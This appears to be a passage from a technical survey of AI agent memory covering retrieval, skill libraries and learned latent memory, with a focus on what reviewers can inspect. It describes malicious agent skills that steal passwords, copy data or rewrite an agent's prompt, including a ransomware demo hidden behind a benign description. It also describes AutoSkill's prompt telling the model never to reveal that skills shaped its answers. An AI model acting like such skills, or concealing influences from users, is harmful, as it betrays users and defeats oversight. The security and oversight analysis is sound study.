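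Telling the model to ignore irrelevant memories helped only partly. It cut the share of worsened settings for GPT-5.4 from 50% to 33%, compared with 7% for neutral memories. A separate model that filtered the memories first removed every misleading one in these scenarios. But in 50 harder cases, where it took some reasoning to see why a memory mattered, the filter let through 10% of the irrelevant memories and kept only 61% of the relevant ones, so a filter like that could easily discard record B.

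*The Right Memory in the Wrong Context* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between relevant and admissible records. A record is relevant if it can answer the request, and admissible if the agent may use it to do so, given whose record it is, what policies apply and whether it is still in force. Admissibility depends on the request as well as the record. For example, a cancelled departure date should not appear in an out-of-office reply, but the agent needs it to explain how the travel plans changed.

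Reliable labels solve part of this problem. When the program used them to search only the records of the right person or project, the share of necessary evidence among the top 20 results rose from 43% to 53% over 3,767 queries. Judging admissibility from text alone is harder, and neither of the two automatic checkers tested could detect violations while wrongly rejecting no more than 1% of the records a task needed. Two human annotators agreed almost completely on whose record something was, less well on whether it was current, and barely better than chance on whether a policy prohibited its use, although few records involved such a policy.

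Wang, Wang and colleagues also track each record's identifier through the store, the search results and the prompt. A log of that kind would show whether record B reached the model on 2 April, or whether the search found it and the program left it out of the prompt, but it wouldn't show whether the model used the record.

### A second agent that reminds the first

A record that reaches the model early in a task can stop affecting its decisions before it is needed, even though the text is still in the context window. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Remember When It Matters*, call this "behavioral state decay". Their remedy, Meta's Proactive Memory Agent, is a second agent that monitors the first and decides when to give it a reminder.

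At every step, the memory agent reads the task description, the last eight messages and its own store. It first edits the store with a few fixed commands that save a fact, save the outcome of an attempt, delete an entry, or update progress notes that the first agent never sees. It then either writes a short reminder for the first agent's next call or writes nothing. In one test, an airline customer claimed Gold status and asked for compensation, but the airline's records listed him as a regular member. The first agent paid him when it ran without reminders. In the run with reminders, the memory agent told it to rely on the verified record.

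Wu and colleagues tested the design on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents carry out tasks on the command line, and τ²-Bench, where they serve simulated airline, retail and telecom customers under company rules. Claude Opus 4.6 acted as the memory agent throughout.

| Benchmark | Model doing the task | Alone | With the memory agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (85 tasks) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.6% | 45.9% |
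| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (85 tasks) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.5% | 45.9% |
| τ²-Bench (278 tasks) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.0% | 61.8% |
| τ²-Bench (278 tasks) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.2% | 68.7% |

Sonnet gained more than Opus, but it had a stronger model reviewing its work at every step. Opus gained two tasks out of 85 on Terminal-Bench. It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from memory. With Sonnet on τ²-Bench, the full system scored 61.2%, while a version in which the second model gave advice without a store scored 60.8%. The store mattered more on airline tasks, where the full system scored 78%, compared with 68% for Sonnet alone and 62% for the version without a store.

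The evidence that the memory agent should sometimes send no reminder is also weak. A version that had to send one at every step scored 61.5%, slightly above the full system, though the full system scored 0.8 points higher when Wu and colleagues weighted the three kinds of customer service equally. Showing the first agent the entire store at every step did worse, at 58.6%. Selecting what to show seems to help more than choosing when to send a reminder.

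The edits and reminders are both text, which helps oversight because a log can show what the first agent received and when. A reviewer could easily find a reminder about certified suppliers sent just before the order. If the memory agent failed to send one, the reviewer would have to notice that it was missing from the log. The tests cover only information gathered within a single task, so they don't establish that the memory agent would recall a rule from three weeks earlier.

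### What memory benchmarks measure

The usual benchmarks for long-term memory test how well a system answers questions about a long history it has been given. Scores on two of the most widely used are near the maximum. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) reports 95.6% on the 500 questions of LongMemEval and 93.6% on LoCoMo for its own system.

These figures depend heavily on the rest of the set-up. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) tested memory systems with smaller models, the best of which scored between 58% and 66% on LongMemEval. When He and colleagues compared systems using GPT-5.6 Luna, plain retrieval with two rounds of search reached 90%, while the best of the eleven dedicated memory systems reached 84%, the same as giving the model the full history. Simple search does well partly because many LongMemEval questions ask for a fact that someone stated outright. On PersonaMem-v2,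 which tests preferences that users only imply, no system in that comparison scored above 51%.

The highest scores are also close to the limit of what the tests can measure. *DolphinBench* (Rathi, Yadav and Singh, 2026) cites an independent audit that found wrong answers in LoCoMo's key for 99 of 1,540 questions. Under strict marking against that key, a system that answered every question correctly would score about 93.6%, the same figure that Agent Zero Memory reports. Differences of a point or two at this level probably mean nothing.

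Other measures evaluate only the search. Recall@K, as Huang and colleagues define it, measures whether the relevant evidence is among the top K results. It is a sensible test of a search engine, and it can predict accuracy well in simple question answering. *What Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) tested a small language model on questions that each needed one stored fact. When the model received the fact, it answered correctly 71% to 75% of the time, so accuracy rose and fell with recall.

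Actions are different, because it is often unclear from an instruction that the agent needs a memory. Rathi and colleagues contrast the question "What messaging platform does the team use?" with an instruction to post an update in the team's channel. From the question, the agent can tell that its history contains a platform and that it should look for it, but given the instruction, it has to realise this itself. The best agent completed 70.67% of their 600 tasks with instructions like this, using Mem0, the product of the company that wrote the benchmark. Agents built on Claude Code and Claude Sonnet 5 completed at most 36%, whichever memory system they used. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *MemoryArena* that agents with nearly perfect scores on LoCoMo did poorly when earlier purchases or travel plans constrained later ones.

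An agent can also ignore a record it has just read. Mishra and Mishra gave agents facts that later changed, such as a customer's address, and then set tasks that required the latest value. With embedding search and GPT-4.1 mini, the retrieved text contained the latest value in 55 cases, which would all count as successes under recall. The agent acted on that value in 30 of them, or possibly somewhat more, since the automatic check sometimes missed a value that the agent had reformatted.

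The same could happen with the helmet order. If the program retrieves two records, B and C both reach the model and recall for the safety rule is perfect, but the agent may still follow C and buy the cheapest helmets. It could also buy certified helmets only because the certified supplier happened to be the cheapest that day, so the order would be correct even though the rule played no part in it. Neither a recall score nor a correct order shows whether the agent used the rule. To find out, someone would have to remove record B, or raise the certified supplier's price, and run the request again.

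## Skill libraries: stored procedures as code and as written instructions

Records A, B and C contain information about a user. The agent can also store skills, which may be programs, written instructions or a mix of the two. People can check programs in ways that don't work for instructions, so the form of a skill matters for oversight as well as performance.

### Voyager's library of programs

Researchers usually trace skill libraries back to Voyager (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), an agent that plays Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft them into tools. Voyager ran on GPT-4 without changing the model's weights, so it had to store what it learned in a library of programs.

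Each cycle begins with GPT-4 proposing a new task that should not be too hard, given the character's inventory, position and surroundings and lists of completed and failed tasks. GPT-4 then writes a program for the task. The prompt includes five stored programs that look relevant and an instruction to write a function general enough to reuse. Voyager runs the program and gives the model any error messages and feedback from the game, such as a message that the character needs two more planks. A second instance of GPT-4 judges whether the character has completed the task and, if not, suggests what to change. After four unsuccessful rounds, Voyager moves on to a different task.

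If the second instance approves, GPT-3.5 writes a short description of the program, and Voyager stores the program under the embedding of that description. For the next task, GPT-3.5 drafts a rough plan, and Voyager searches for programs whose descriptions are close to the plan and the latest game feedback. New programs can call old ones, so a program that crafts a pickaxe could reuse an earlier one that collects wood.

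Within 160 rounds of prompting, the character obtained 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as comparable agents. When Wang and colleagues chose tasks at random, the number of items fell by 93%, and when they instead removed the second instance's check, it fell by 73%. Without the library, progress levelled off in the later stages. Simple tools took about as many rounds with or without the library, but one of three runs with it reached diamond tools, compared with none of three without it.

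The library mainly reduced the number of rounds Voyager needed to finish a task. On four unfamiliar tasks in a fresh game world, Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts with its library and in 11 of 12 without it, but the average number of rounds per task ranged from 18 to 21 with the library, compared with 26 to 36 without it. The programs also helped another agent, AutoGPT, which failed all 12 attempts by itself and succeeded in four with Voyager's library.

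All this depends on GPT-4's judgement of programs that GPT-4 wrote. Wang and colleagues report that the check sometimes missed a success, such as when it did not recognise spider string as a sign that the character had beaten a spider. This kind of error keeps a good program out of the library. Wrongly approving a bad program would do more damage, because later programs could call it.

### Skills from an agent's own runs

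Voyager learns by setting itself tasks. Other systems search the agent's past work for procedures worth keeping, a method researchers call workflow induction. A model reads the log of a successful run, removes the details specific to that run, and writes the rest as a function or a list of steps. If the purchasing agent had ordered desk chairs by searching three catalogues, comparing prices and filling in a form, induction would replace "desk chairs" with a blank and keep the steps.

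The model has to decide which parts of the log belong to the procedure and which are just details. In the log of the chair order, "choose the cheapest supplier" looks like a step, and the log doesn't mention safety equipment. Induction can therefore produce the same false generalisation as record C, this time as an instruction for placing orders.

Using evidence from beyond a single run can reduce this risk. *MUSE-Autoskill* (Lin, Li et al., 2026) describes two systems that do this. SkillGen compares successful runs with failed ones, and EvoSkill keeps a new or edited skill only if it improves results on tasks set aside for testing. Either method could catch a bad purchasing skill, but only if the runs or test tasks included buying safety equipment.

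*SimSkill* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) combined Voyager's self-set tasks with induction in a traffic simulator. One agent proposes a task, a second attempts it and a third checks the evidence. SimSkill then condenses the outcome into skills, and it wrote 150 in about 80 unattended hours. It also logs each attempt, including failures, with the scripts it ran and the stored items it used, so an inspector who doubts a result can look up which skills contributed to it.

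### Skills as folders

Anthropic introduced a format called Agent Skills in October 2025 and has released it as an open standard. Each skill is a folder with a file named SKILL.md, which contains a name, a description and instructions in ordinary language. The folder can also hold scripts, reference documents and templates. A skill for the purchasing agent might look like this:

```
order-supplies/
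    SKILL.md
    scripts/place_order.py
    references/certified-suppliers.csv

SKILL.md:
name: order-supplies
description: Orders office supplies such as paper and furniture.

1. Collect prices from all suppliers.
2. For safety equipment, keep only the suppliers listed in
   references/certified-suppliers.csv.
3. Run scripts/place_order.py with the cheapest supplier left.
```

The program that runs the agent loads such a skill in stages. At first the model sees only the name and description. If the skill seems to fit the task, the model reads the instructions, and it opens the other files or runs the scripts only when it needs them. An agent can therefore have many skills without filling its context window. But whether the model reads the instructions then depends heavily on the description. The description above doesn't mention safety equipment, so a model with an order for helmets might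 never open the file, and step 2 would have no effect.

Several coding agents support the format, including Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and people share skills on public sites. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about 2 million skills, compared with 37,000 in a snapshot from January 2026. The newer figure combines several sources and counts a skill once for each source it appears in. The median SKILL.md is about 1,200 tokens long, which a person can read in a few minutes.

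### Human-written and agent-written skills

To measure whether skills help, Li and colleagues collected 87 tasks from fields such as finance, natural science and office work, each with skills that people had selected for it. Test programs, not models, graded the results. Across 18 combinations of a model and the program that runs it, skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%.

That gain is probably larger than most users would see. Li and colleagues rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and every remaining task came with skills that suited it. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) used 84 tasks from the benchmark and found that performance dropped substantially when agents had to decide which skills to load, and when the useful skills were mixed with unrelated ones. In the hardest settings, agents had to search a collection of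 34,000 skills.

Human-written skills also made results worse on 13 of the 87 tasks. In the cases Li and colleagues examined, the skill prescribed a procedure that was correct but too heavy, or that displaced a better approach the model would otherwise have taken. They blame skills that present one correct procedure without guidance on when to use it. Short and medium-length skills raised pass rates by 19 to 22 points, while the most exhaustive ones raised them by less than one. Shorter skills also give reviewers less to read.

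Agents did much worse when they wrote the skills themselves. In three combinations, Li and colleagues had the agent write skills first and then attempt the task with only those skills, and all three scored lower than with no skills. Sometimes the agent never found the skills it had written, sometimes writing them took the place of work on the task, and sometimes they were written confidently but wrong. *SoK* (2026), a survey, reports an average loss of only 1.3 points in an earlier edition of the benchmark and calls for independent replication.

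Lin and colleagues got better results with MUSE-Autoskill, which usually writes a skill after solving a task. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of skill added to the score achieved without skills.

| Study | Agent | Human-written skills | Agent-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: agent writes skills before the attempt | Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | +18.2 | −8.1 |
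| | Codex with GPT-5.5 | +19.7 | −11.3 |
| | Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | +24.8 | −11.5 |
| Lin and colleagues: agent writes skills from an earlier successful run | Claude Code with GPT-5.5 | +13.7 | +1.8 |
| | Codex with GPT-5.5 | +12.8 | +2.7 |
| | MUSE-Autoskill with GPT-5.5 | +12.7 | +6.5 |

The two studies used different subsets and scoring rules, and *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) reports that the benchmark's tasks have changed between versions, so the size of the difference means little. Its direction suggests that a model writes better procedures from experience than from general knowledge.

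### MUSE-Autoskill and AutoSkill

MUSE-Autoskill maintains its own skill library and shows the agent a catalogue of it at the start of a task. If no skill fits, the agent can call a built-in skill that creates a new one, starting with SKILL.md and adding scripts and tests where they seem useful. If the new skill has tests, the program runs them in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own files, and keeps the skill out of the library until they pass. Without tests, it relies on weaker checks, such as whether the procedure runs without errors. When a check fails, the model reads the error and patches the skill.

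Each skill also has a file of notes that the agent adds to as it uses the skill, such as known failures or quirks in the input. The program includes these notes with the instructions when it next loads the skill. The agent can also merge overlapping skills and remove those that keep failing or go unused. Because of these notes and merges, a skill's behavior can change after someone has reviewed it, even if its scripts haven't changed.

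Lin and colleagues tested the system on 75 tasks from SkillsBench, five times each. It scored 47.0% without skills, 53.4% with its own and 59.7% with human-written ones. The system wrote skills for only 47 of the tasks, and Lin and colleagues counted the other 28 as zero in the overall result for its own skills. On the 47 tasks, it scored 85.2% with its own skills, 81.2% with human-written ones and 74.9% with none. Judging by the published figures, the system also scored zero on the other 28 without skills, but about 24% with human-written ones. So it wrote useful procedures only for tasks it could already solve at least some of the time, while people could supply knowledge it lacked.

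Even the result on the 47 tasks comes from a favorable test, because each skill was drawn from a successful run of the same task later used to test it. Lin and colleagues inspected all 50 skills and found no stored answers, but some contained file names, locations or numerical ranges from the original run. On SkillLearnBench, a second benchmark with 100 test cases, the agent scored 43% without skills, 48% with its own skills and 72% with human-written ones.

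Although the design suggests a larger role for tests, only four of the 50 skills included any, and 45 consisted of only a SKILL.md file. One skill for controlling a simulated heating system lowered the success rate from 80% to 20%. It preserved a calibration routine that had worked in the original run, but in new runs random variation in the measurements sometimes caused the routine to produce unstable settings.

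*AutoSkill* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a separate system with a similar name, learns from what users ask for rather than from how a task went. A model reads recent user messages and looks for lasting preferences or procedures, ignoring one-off requests. A model given a second prompt then compares each candidate with the closest existing skill and decides whether to add, merge or discard it. The system extracted 1,858 skills from about 22,500 long conversations. One of them, for rewriting English text in a professional tone, had gone through 34 updates.

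This method suits record B better than induction from completed orders, because the user stated the safety rule in words. AutoSkill's merging prompt also includes an instruction to keep important checks from the existing skill. If the model dropped the safety rule during a merge anyway, a reviewer could find the loss by comparing versions, provided someone had saved them. Under Yang and colleagues' update rule, the merged skill replaces the old one, so the version number would show only that the skill had changed.

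AutoSkill also makes the influence of stored skills harder for users to notice, because its prompt for writing replies instructs the model never to mention that it received them. A user could open and edit the SKILL.md files, but would first have to suspect that a skill had shaped the answer.

### What a reviewer can check

A reviewer's options for checking that the purchasing agent follows the safety rule depend on whether the rule is a written instruction or code. In the folder above, it is a written instruction in step 2. The company could instead put it in the script, so that `place_order.py` refuses any order for safety equipment from a supplier that isn't on the certified list.

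| Check | Script | Written instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Shows the operations a computer will carry out | Shows what the model should do, not what it will do |
| Type-check | Finds some errors before the script runs, such as text where a number belongs | No equivalent |
| Test | Can give the same result each time if the inputs and surrounding software stay the same | Needs repeated runs with the model that will use them |
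| Sandbox | Limits the files and network connections the script can reach | Limits the tools of the agent that follows them |
| Sign | Confirms who published the file and that nobody has altered it since | The same |
| Version | Shows exactly which lines changed | Shows the changed wording, whose effect may be hard to predict |

A script that enforces the rule will reject an uncertified supplier whichever model calls it, but only if someone has classified helmets as safety equipment and the agent can't place orders another way. If step 2 is a written instruction instead, the model could handle an unfamiliar product more sensibly, but it could also misread or skip the step.

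SkillsBench shows how much the effect of a skill depends on the model and the program around it. The same skills raised GLM 5.1's pass rate by 25.7 points and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's by 4.1. With Claude Opus 4.7, the gain was 18.2 points in Claude Code and 11.1 in OpenHands, another program for running agents. Li and colleagues also observed agents that acknowledged a skill but did not use it. A reviewer who approves written instructions after testing them with one model would have to test them again when the company changes models.

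Tests of code have limits too, because they cover only the cases someone thought to try. If the order script had no safety rule, it could pass every test on chairs, paper and printers, and then buy uncertified helmets. A type-checker wouldn't catch this, since the names of certified and uncertified suppliers are both valid text.

A fault in one skill can spread to the skills that call it. If a script for finding suppliers treats an expired certificate as valid, the scripts that call it to order helmets, gloves and fire extinguishers will all repeat the error, though correcting that one script fixes them all. Two skills that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together, for example if one reads customer files and the other posts text to a public site. *SkillProbe* (2026) identifies such combinations as a gap in earlier security surveys, along with mismatches between a skill's description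 and its behavior.

In December 2025, researchers at Cato CTRL demonstrated such a mismatch with a skill described as a tool for creating animated images, which could also download and run ransomware that locks a victim's files until they pay. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the demonstration an example of a "consent gap". Users approve a skill based on its description, and it can then read files, download code and open network connections without further approval.

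Careful human review is slow. The security researchers who labelled skills for Liu and colleagues spent 15 to 30 minutes on each. At that speed, one person would need 38 to 75 hours to review the 150 skills that SimSkill wrote in 80 hours. A company with many agents would have to choose which skills to review this carefully, perhaps starting with those that can spend money or send data elsewhere.

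### Surveys of public collections

Liu and colleagues gathered skills from two public marketplaces in December 2025 and analysed 31,132 of them. A rule-based scanner searched for risky patterns in the scripts and instructions, and a set of language-model tools looked for problems such as manipulative instructions and exposed passwords. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then reviewed anything either flagged. The process found at least one weakness in 26.1% of the skills. The odds of a weakness were about twice as high for skills with scripts as for those with instructions alone.

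To measure accuracy, two researchers labelled 200 skills by hand. In this sample, the process flagged 82.5% of the skills that had a weakness, and 86.7% of the skills it flagged had one. Liu and colleagues estimate that between 23% and 30% of all skills have a weakness. They had to leave out skills whose source had disappeared, which may have included some that a site had removed as dangerous.

A weakness in this sense doesn't imply harmful intent. In a closer look at 1,218 skills, the most common weakness was a script that installs other software without specifying an exact version, so a later, compromised version could be installed. Legitimate security-testing tools also set off the scanner. Liu and colleagues considered the patterns in 5.2% of skills serious enough to suggest malice, but the scan couldn't establish the publishers' intent.

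Studies that confirm malicious behaviour find much smaller numbers. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a survey of 98,380 skills from public registries that confirmed 157 (about 0.16%) as malicious from their behaviour. *MalSkills* (2026) ran a detector that combines neural and rule-based analysis on a collection of about 150,000 skills. It flagged 620, and two of the researchers examined each one by hand and confirmed 400 as malicious. They didn't review the unflagged skills in the same way, so the collection may contain more malicious skills. Of the 400 confirmed, 262 were previously undisclosed and came from three registries that already claimed to scan for threats.

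*MalSkillBench* (2026) classified 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, a public registry, and found mainly attacks that criminals already hide in ordinary software packages, such as stealing passwords and copying private data. These attacks are easier to disguise in a skill because it runs while the agent works on a user's task, so reading a password can look like part of setting up a login. One skill's description called it an agent that "expands, adapts, and evolves", and its script rewrote the prompt of the agent using it.

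These surveys examined skills that people had published. The purchasing agent could write a skill for itself after ordering desk chairs, and that skill would never pass through a registry. Scanning it would probably not help either, because an instruction to choose the cheapest supplier looks harmless unless the scanner also has access to record B.

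## Learned memory: vectors, caches and weight updates

The records and skills described so far are text or code, and the agent uses vectors only to search for them. But a language model converts text into numbers before processing it, so a program can store those numbers instead of the text. If the purchasing agent stored its safety rule this way, the model could use the rule directly, but a person who opened the store would see only numbers.

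### Where memory can enter a model

A model turns each token into an embedding and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer produces a new list of numbers for the token, known as a hidden state. Within a layer, an operation called attention lets the model draw on earlier tokens while it processes the current one. The layer computes a query q for the current token, and a key k and a value v for every token so far. It then mixes the values:

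output = Σⱼ wⱼvⱼ, where wⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σₜ exp(q·kₜ/√d)

Here d is the length of each key. A token whose key closely matches the query gets a large weight w, so its value contributes most. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the program saves them in a key-value cache instead of computing them again.

A program can give a model memory by adding vectors to its input, restoring saved hidden states, or loading a saved cache. It can also change the model's weights or attach an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights.

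Hu and colleagues call memory held in a model's internal states "latent memory" and divide it into three kinds by origin. Generated memory consists of new vectors that a model produces to represent a text. Reused memory consists of states that the model computed during normal processing and the program saved. The Memorizing Transformers design, for example, keeps old keys and values and searches them for the closest matches. Transformed memory consists of saved states that the program has pruned, merged or compressed.

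Reuse loses no detail, but it takes a lot of space. According to *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025), the cache for a 128,000-token text takes 84 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion weights. Pruning saves space at the risk of losing something important. Scissorhands, one of the transforming methods in the survey, drops tokens with low attention scores when the cache is full. If the safety rule received little attention while the agent ordered paper, a method like this could discard it before the agent ordered helmets.

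### Generated vectors: NextMem and Memorilla

*NextMem* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, built on the 8-billion-weight model Qwen3-8B, that turns a passage into 15 vectors and can later turn them back into text. To write a record, the program gives the model the passage followed by a special marker. It takes the final hidden state at the last position as the first vector, appends that vector to the input, and runs the model again to get the second. After 15 rounds it stores the vectors, which don't change unless the program encodes the passage again. To read the record, the program can place the vectors in a model's input or pass them to a decoder, which writes out the passage word by word. The encoder and decoder are the same model with different adapters.

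Training has two stages. In the first, the decoder learns to repeat a passage that it can see in full. The second trains only the encoder, replacing the first part of the passage with one vector, then a longer part with two vectors, and so on. The encoder can lower the error only by storing the missing words in the vectors.

*MEMORILLA* (Fallahpour, Idehpour and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates new memory vectors for each user request. Beforehand, a standard embedding model turns each document, such as a past conversation, into one stored vector. When a request arrives, a trained memory module starts with 16 blank slots, adjusts them to the request, and uses attention to bring in information from every stored vector. It then converts the slots into 16 input vectors for the main model, whose weights stay fixed. The store changes only when someone adds, edits or removes a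 document.

Memorilla averaged 49.7 across eight benchmarks, the highest of any system compared, while Mem0 averaged 38.0. Memorilla had an advantage because its memory module had trained on the training portions of the same benchmarks. On questions about long stories, it beat ordinary retrieval by 7 points on "how" questions and 5 on "why" questions, but lost by about 3 on "who" and "which" questions. Fallahpour and colleagues acknowledge that it can lose fine detail. A purchasing agent with this memory might lose the name of the certified supplier while keeping the general idea that safety matters.

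They also tested it on an agent playing text adventure games, where the program stored each completed turn as a new document. The agent could read its history as text in every condition, and the memory module added eight vectors. A module trained on the games' rewards raised the agent's success rate from 18.6% to 24.2%, while an untrained module lowered it to 15.3%.

Memorilla gives an inspector less information than text retrieval does. A text search that returns five records produces a list of what the model received. In Memorilla, every document in the store can contribute a little to the 16 vectors, so if the agent bought uncertified helmets, the inspector would have no list to check whether record B had reached the model.

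### Trained caches and saved hidden states

A cartridge is a small key-value cache that stands in for a large body of text. Eyuboglu and colleagues start with a short cache and train its keys and values, leaving the model unchanged:

1. The program splits the text into chunks and has the model write questions and answers about each one.
2. It records the probabilities that the model gives to each next token when it can see the chunk.
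3. It runs the model on the same conversations with the cartridge in place of the chunk, and adjusts the cartridge to bring the two sets of probabilities closer together.

The finished cartridge is fixed until someone trains it again. To use it, the program loads it as if the model had just read the text, then adds the user's request. On long-document benchmarks, cartridges performed as well as giving the model the full text, while using 38.6 times less memory. Eyuboglu and colleagues also tried training the cache to predict the text itself, without the questions. That cache memorised the text perfectly and was 107 times smaller than the original, but the model answered other kinds of question badly when using it.

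A single cartridge for a whole collection is awkward for an agent because adding or changing one document means retraining the whole cartridge. In *Cartridges at Scale*, Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026) trained one per document instead. On multiple-choice questions about 20 fictional patients, the model scored 73.6% with only the right patient's cartridge loaded, but 26.0% with all 20 loaded, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Eyuboglu and colleagues had reported that separately trained cartridges could be combined, so the drop seems to depend at least partly on how many are loaded. Training the cartridges with others loaded largely solved the problem, raising the scores to 79.0% with the right cartridge alone and 77.8% with all 20.

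How much accuracy a cartridge loses under compression depends on the text. Going from 2-fold to 100-fold compression lowered accuracy from 78.6% to 76.4% on questions about stories and articles, and from 62.7% to 23.0% on calculations from financial reports. A supplier's price list is more like a financial report than a story, so a purchasing agent that relied on a heavily compressed version of the list could easily get prices wrong.

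*ElasticMem* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) saves hidden states instead of keys and values. For each piece of text, it stores the original words, one hidden state for searching, and a cache of the last few hidden states. After the program finds the best matches for a request, a learned policy sets how many saved states the model receives from each match, from none to a fixed maximum.

Its search is harder to follow than one that uses a written query. The model first produces one ordinary token, and the program uses the hidden state at that token to find records. Feng and colleagues note that the token's surface meaning does not affect the search. A log might therefore show that the model produced the word "the" before it searched, but an inspector could not tell from that word what the model was looking for.

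### Adapters and weights that change during use

An adapter adds a small correction to a model's fixed weights. The most common kind, LoRA, replaces a table of weights W with W + BA, where A and B are much thinner tables. Training changes only A and B. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights, while A and B together contain 65,536 if each is 8 numbers across on its shorter side. The program can load an adapter for one customer and remove it for the next. Hu and colleagues see this as a way to update or roll back memory without disturbing the base model. Changing the base weights takes further training, which is expensive and can erase older knowledge.

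Both kinds of change usually happen in separate training runs, but Titans (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) learns while it processes its input. Alongside attention, it has a small neural network that serves as memory. For each new piece of input, the model computes a key and a value, then adjusts the network's weights to bring its output for that key closer to the value. Unexpected input produces a larger error and so a larger change, while old content gradually decays. To read the memory, the model passes a query through the network and uses the output. These weights count as external memory only if the program saves them for later tasks.

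A toy memory with two weights shows what this does to individual records. Suppose desk chairs have the key (1, 0) and safety equipment has the key (0.6, 0.8). The keys overlap because both are company purchases. An output of 1 means that price should decide the purchase, and −1 means that it should play no part. The output for a key k is w·k, and each record changes the weights w by this rule, where v is the output that the record calls for:

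w′ = w + (v − w·k)k

| | Weights | Output for chairs | Output for safety equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any record | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| After record A (chairs, v = 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 |
| After record B (safety equipment, v = −1) | (0.04, −1.28) | 0.04 | −1 |

Record A concerned only chairs, but it also pushed the output for safety equipment towards the cheapest supplier. Record B corrected that and almost erased what the memory had learned about chairs. A real network has far more weights and learns in smaller steps, so it can separate records better, but the records still share weights. In *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents*, Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026) object that memories of this kind only move the problem of forgetting from the main model to the memory network.

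When Eyuboglu and colleagues reviewed Titans-style memory in 2025, it required training a model from scratch, nobody had validated it on large models, and it performed worse than ordinary attention on tasks that depend on recalling details.

### Reading a learned record

Like a search embedding, a learned vector cannot be read directly. *The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about models' internal states in general. An inspector can examine a learned vector indirectly by decoding it into text, tracing it to the text it came from, or training a second program to detect particular information in it.

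NextMem gives the best evidence on decoding. Its reconstruction scores (F1) measure how much the decoded passage's words overlap with the original's. The last three columns show how often the model answered questions correctly from the vectors, the decoded text and the original text.

| Dataset | Reconstruction (F1) | From vectors | From decoded text | From original text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.98 | 51.8% | 80.7% | 93.5% |
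| SQuAD | 0.89 | 32.2% | 75.7% | 93.4% |
| LoCoMo | 0.96 | 28.7% | 54.1% | 69.9% |
| LongMemEval | 0.94 | 19.7% | 54.0% | 69.7% |

The decoder recovered most of the words on all four datasets and scored 0.86 on a fifth, RACE, but the model made poor use of the same vectors when it received them directly. With ICAE, an older method that used 128 vectors, reconstructions scored only 0.61 to 0.79, yet the model answered 50% to 86% of the questions directly from the vectors. How well a vector decodes therefore isn't a reliable sign of how much it affects the model's answers, so an inspector who wants to know what drove a purchase can't rely on the decoded text alone.

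Decoded text can score high and still contain serious mistakes. If the decoder returned record B with "cheap" in place of "certified", 12 of the 13 words would still match, for a score of 0.92. Record B is also only one sentence long, and Zhang, Li and colleagues saw slightly worse results on short passages, possibly because the decoder made things up.

Decoding text from weights looks harder. DyPRAG, which converts each passage into an adapter, scored between 0.03 and 0.13 in the same comparison. But this result covers only one method and one decoding procedure, and a better decoder might recover more.

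Hu and colleagues suggest that latent memory inherently protects privacy because it is hard to read. NextMem's results are evidence against this, at least for vectors whose decoder is available. Fallahpour and colleagues also warn that Memorilla's stored embeddings can contain sensitive information. Someone who stole both the vectors and the decoder could read user history that an inspector without the decoder could not.

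Tracing is easier because it depends on what the program saves alongside the vectors. ElasticMem keeps the source text with each record's hidden states, so a log could show that record C supplied six vectors to the helmet order and record B none. *Implicit Graph, Explicit Retrieval* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes LatentGraphMem, which makes more of the process readable. It extracts facts as two things and the relation between them, computes a vector for each fact, and uses the vectors to choose which facts to retrieve. The model that answers receives the chosen facts as text, so an inspector can read exactly what reached it. The inspector still can't read why those facts were chosen, because the choice depends on the vectors, as in any embedding search.

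If each document has its own cartridge, a cartridge can be traced to its document in the same way. This identifies the source, but doesn't show which parts of the document survived compression or how the model uses them. *Learned Structure in Cartridges* (2025) took a first look at how the model uses what survives, and its subtitle describes the trained keys as routers that different cartridges could share.

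The third approach is probing. To check for safety rules, an inspector would encode many passages with such rules and many without, and train a small classifier to tell their vectors apart. If it succeeds on new examples, the vectors contain that information, but the agent may not use it. The classifier could also miss information stored in a form too complicated for it to detect. An inspector has to decide in advance what to look for, so a probe for safety rules won't reveal an unexpected preference for one supplier.

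Zhang, Li and colleagues studied the layout of NextMem's vectors by replacing the names in an eight-sentence paragraph, one sentence after another, and measuring which vectors changed. Earlier sentences mainly affected earlier vectors, and later sentences mainly affected later ones. This could help an inspector find, or even edit, the part of a record that holds the safety rule.

### Why a good reconstruction isn't a full account

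If the decoder returns record B word for word, the vectors contain that sentence, but they may also contain other information.

NextMem's vectors have plenty of room for the passage they encode. Each of Qwen3-8B's hidden states has 4,096 numbers, so 15 of them take about 30 kilobytes even when NextMem compresses each number to four bits. A 128-token passage takes well under one kilobyte as text. NextMem therefore shortens the model's input but uses far more storage than the text would.

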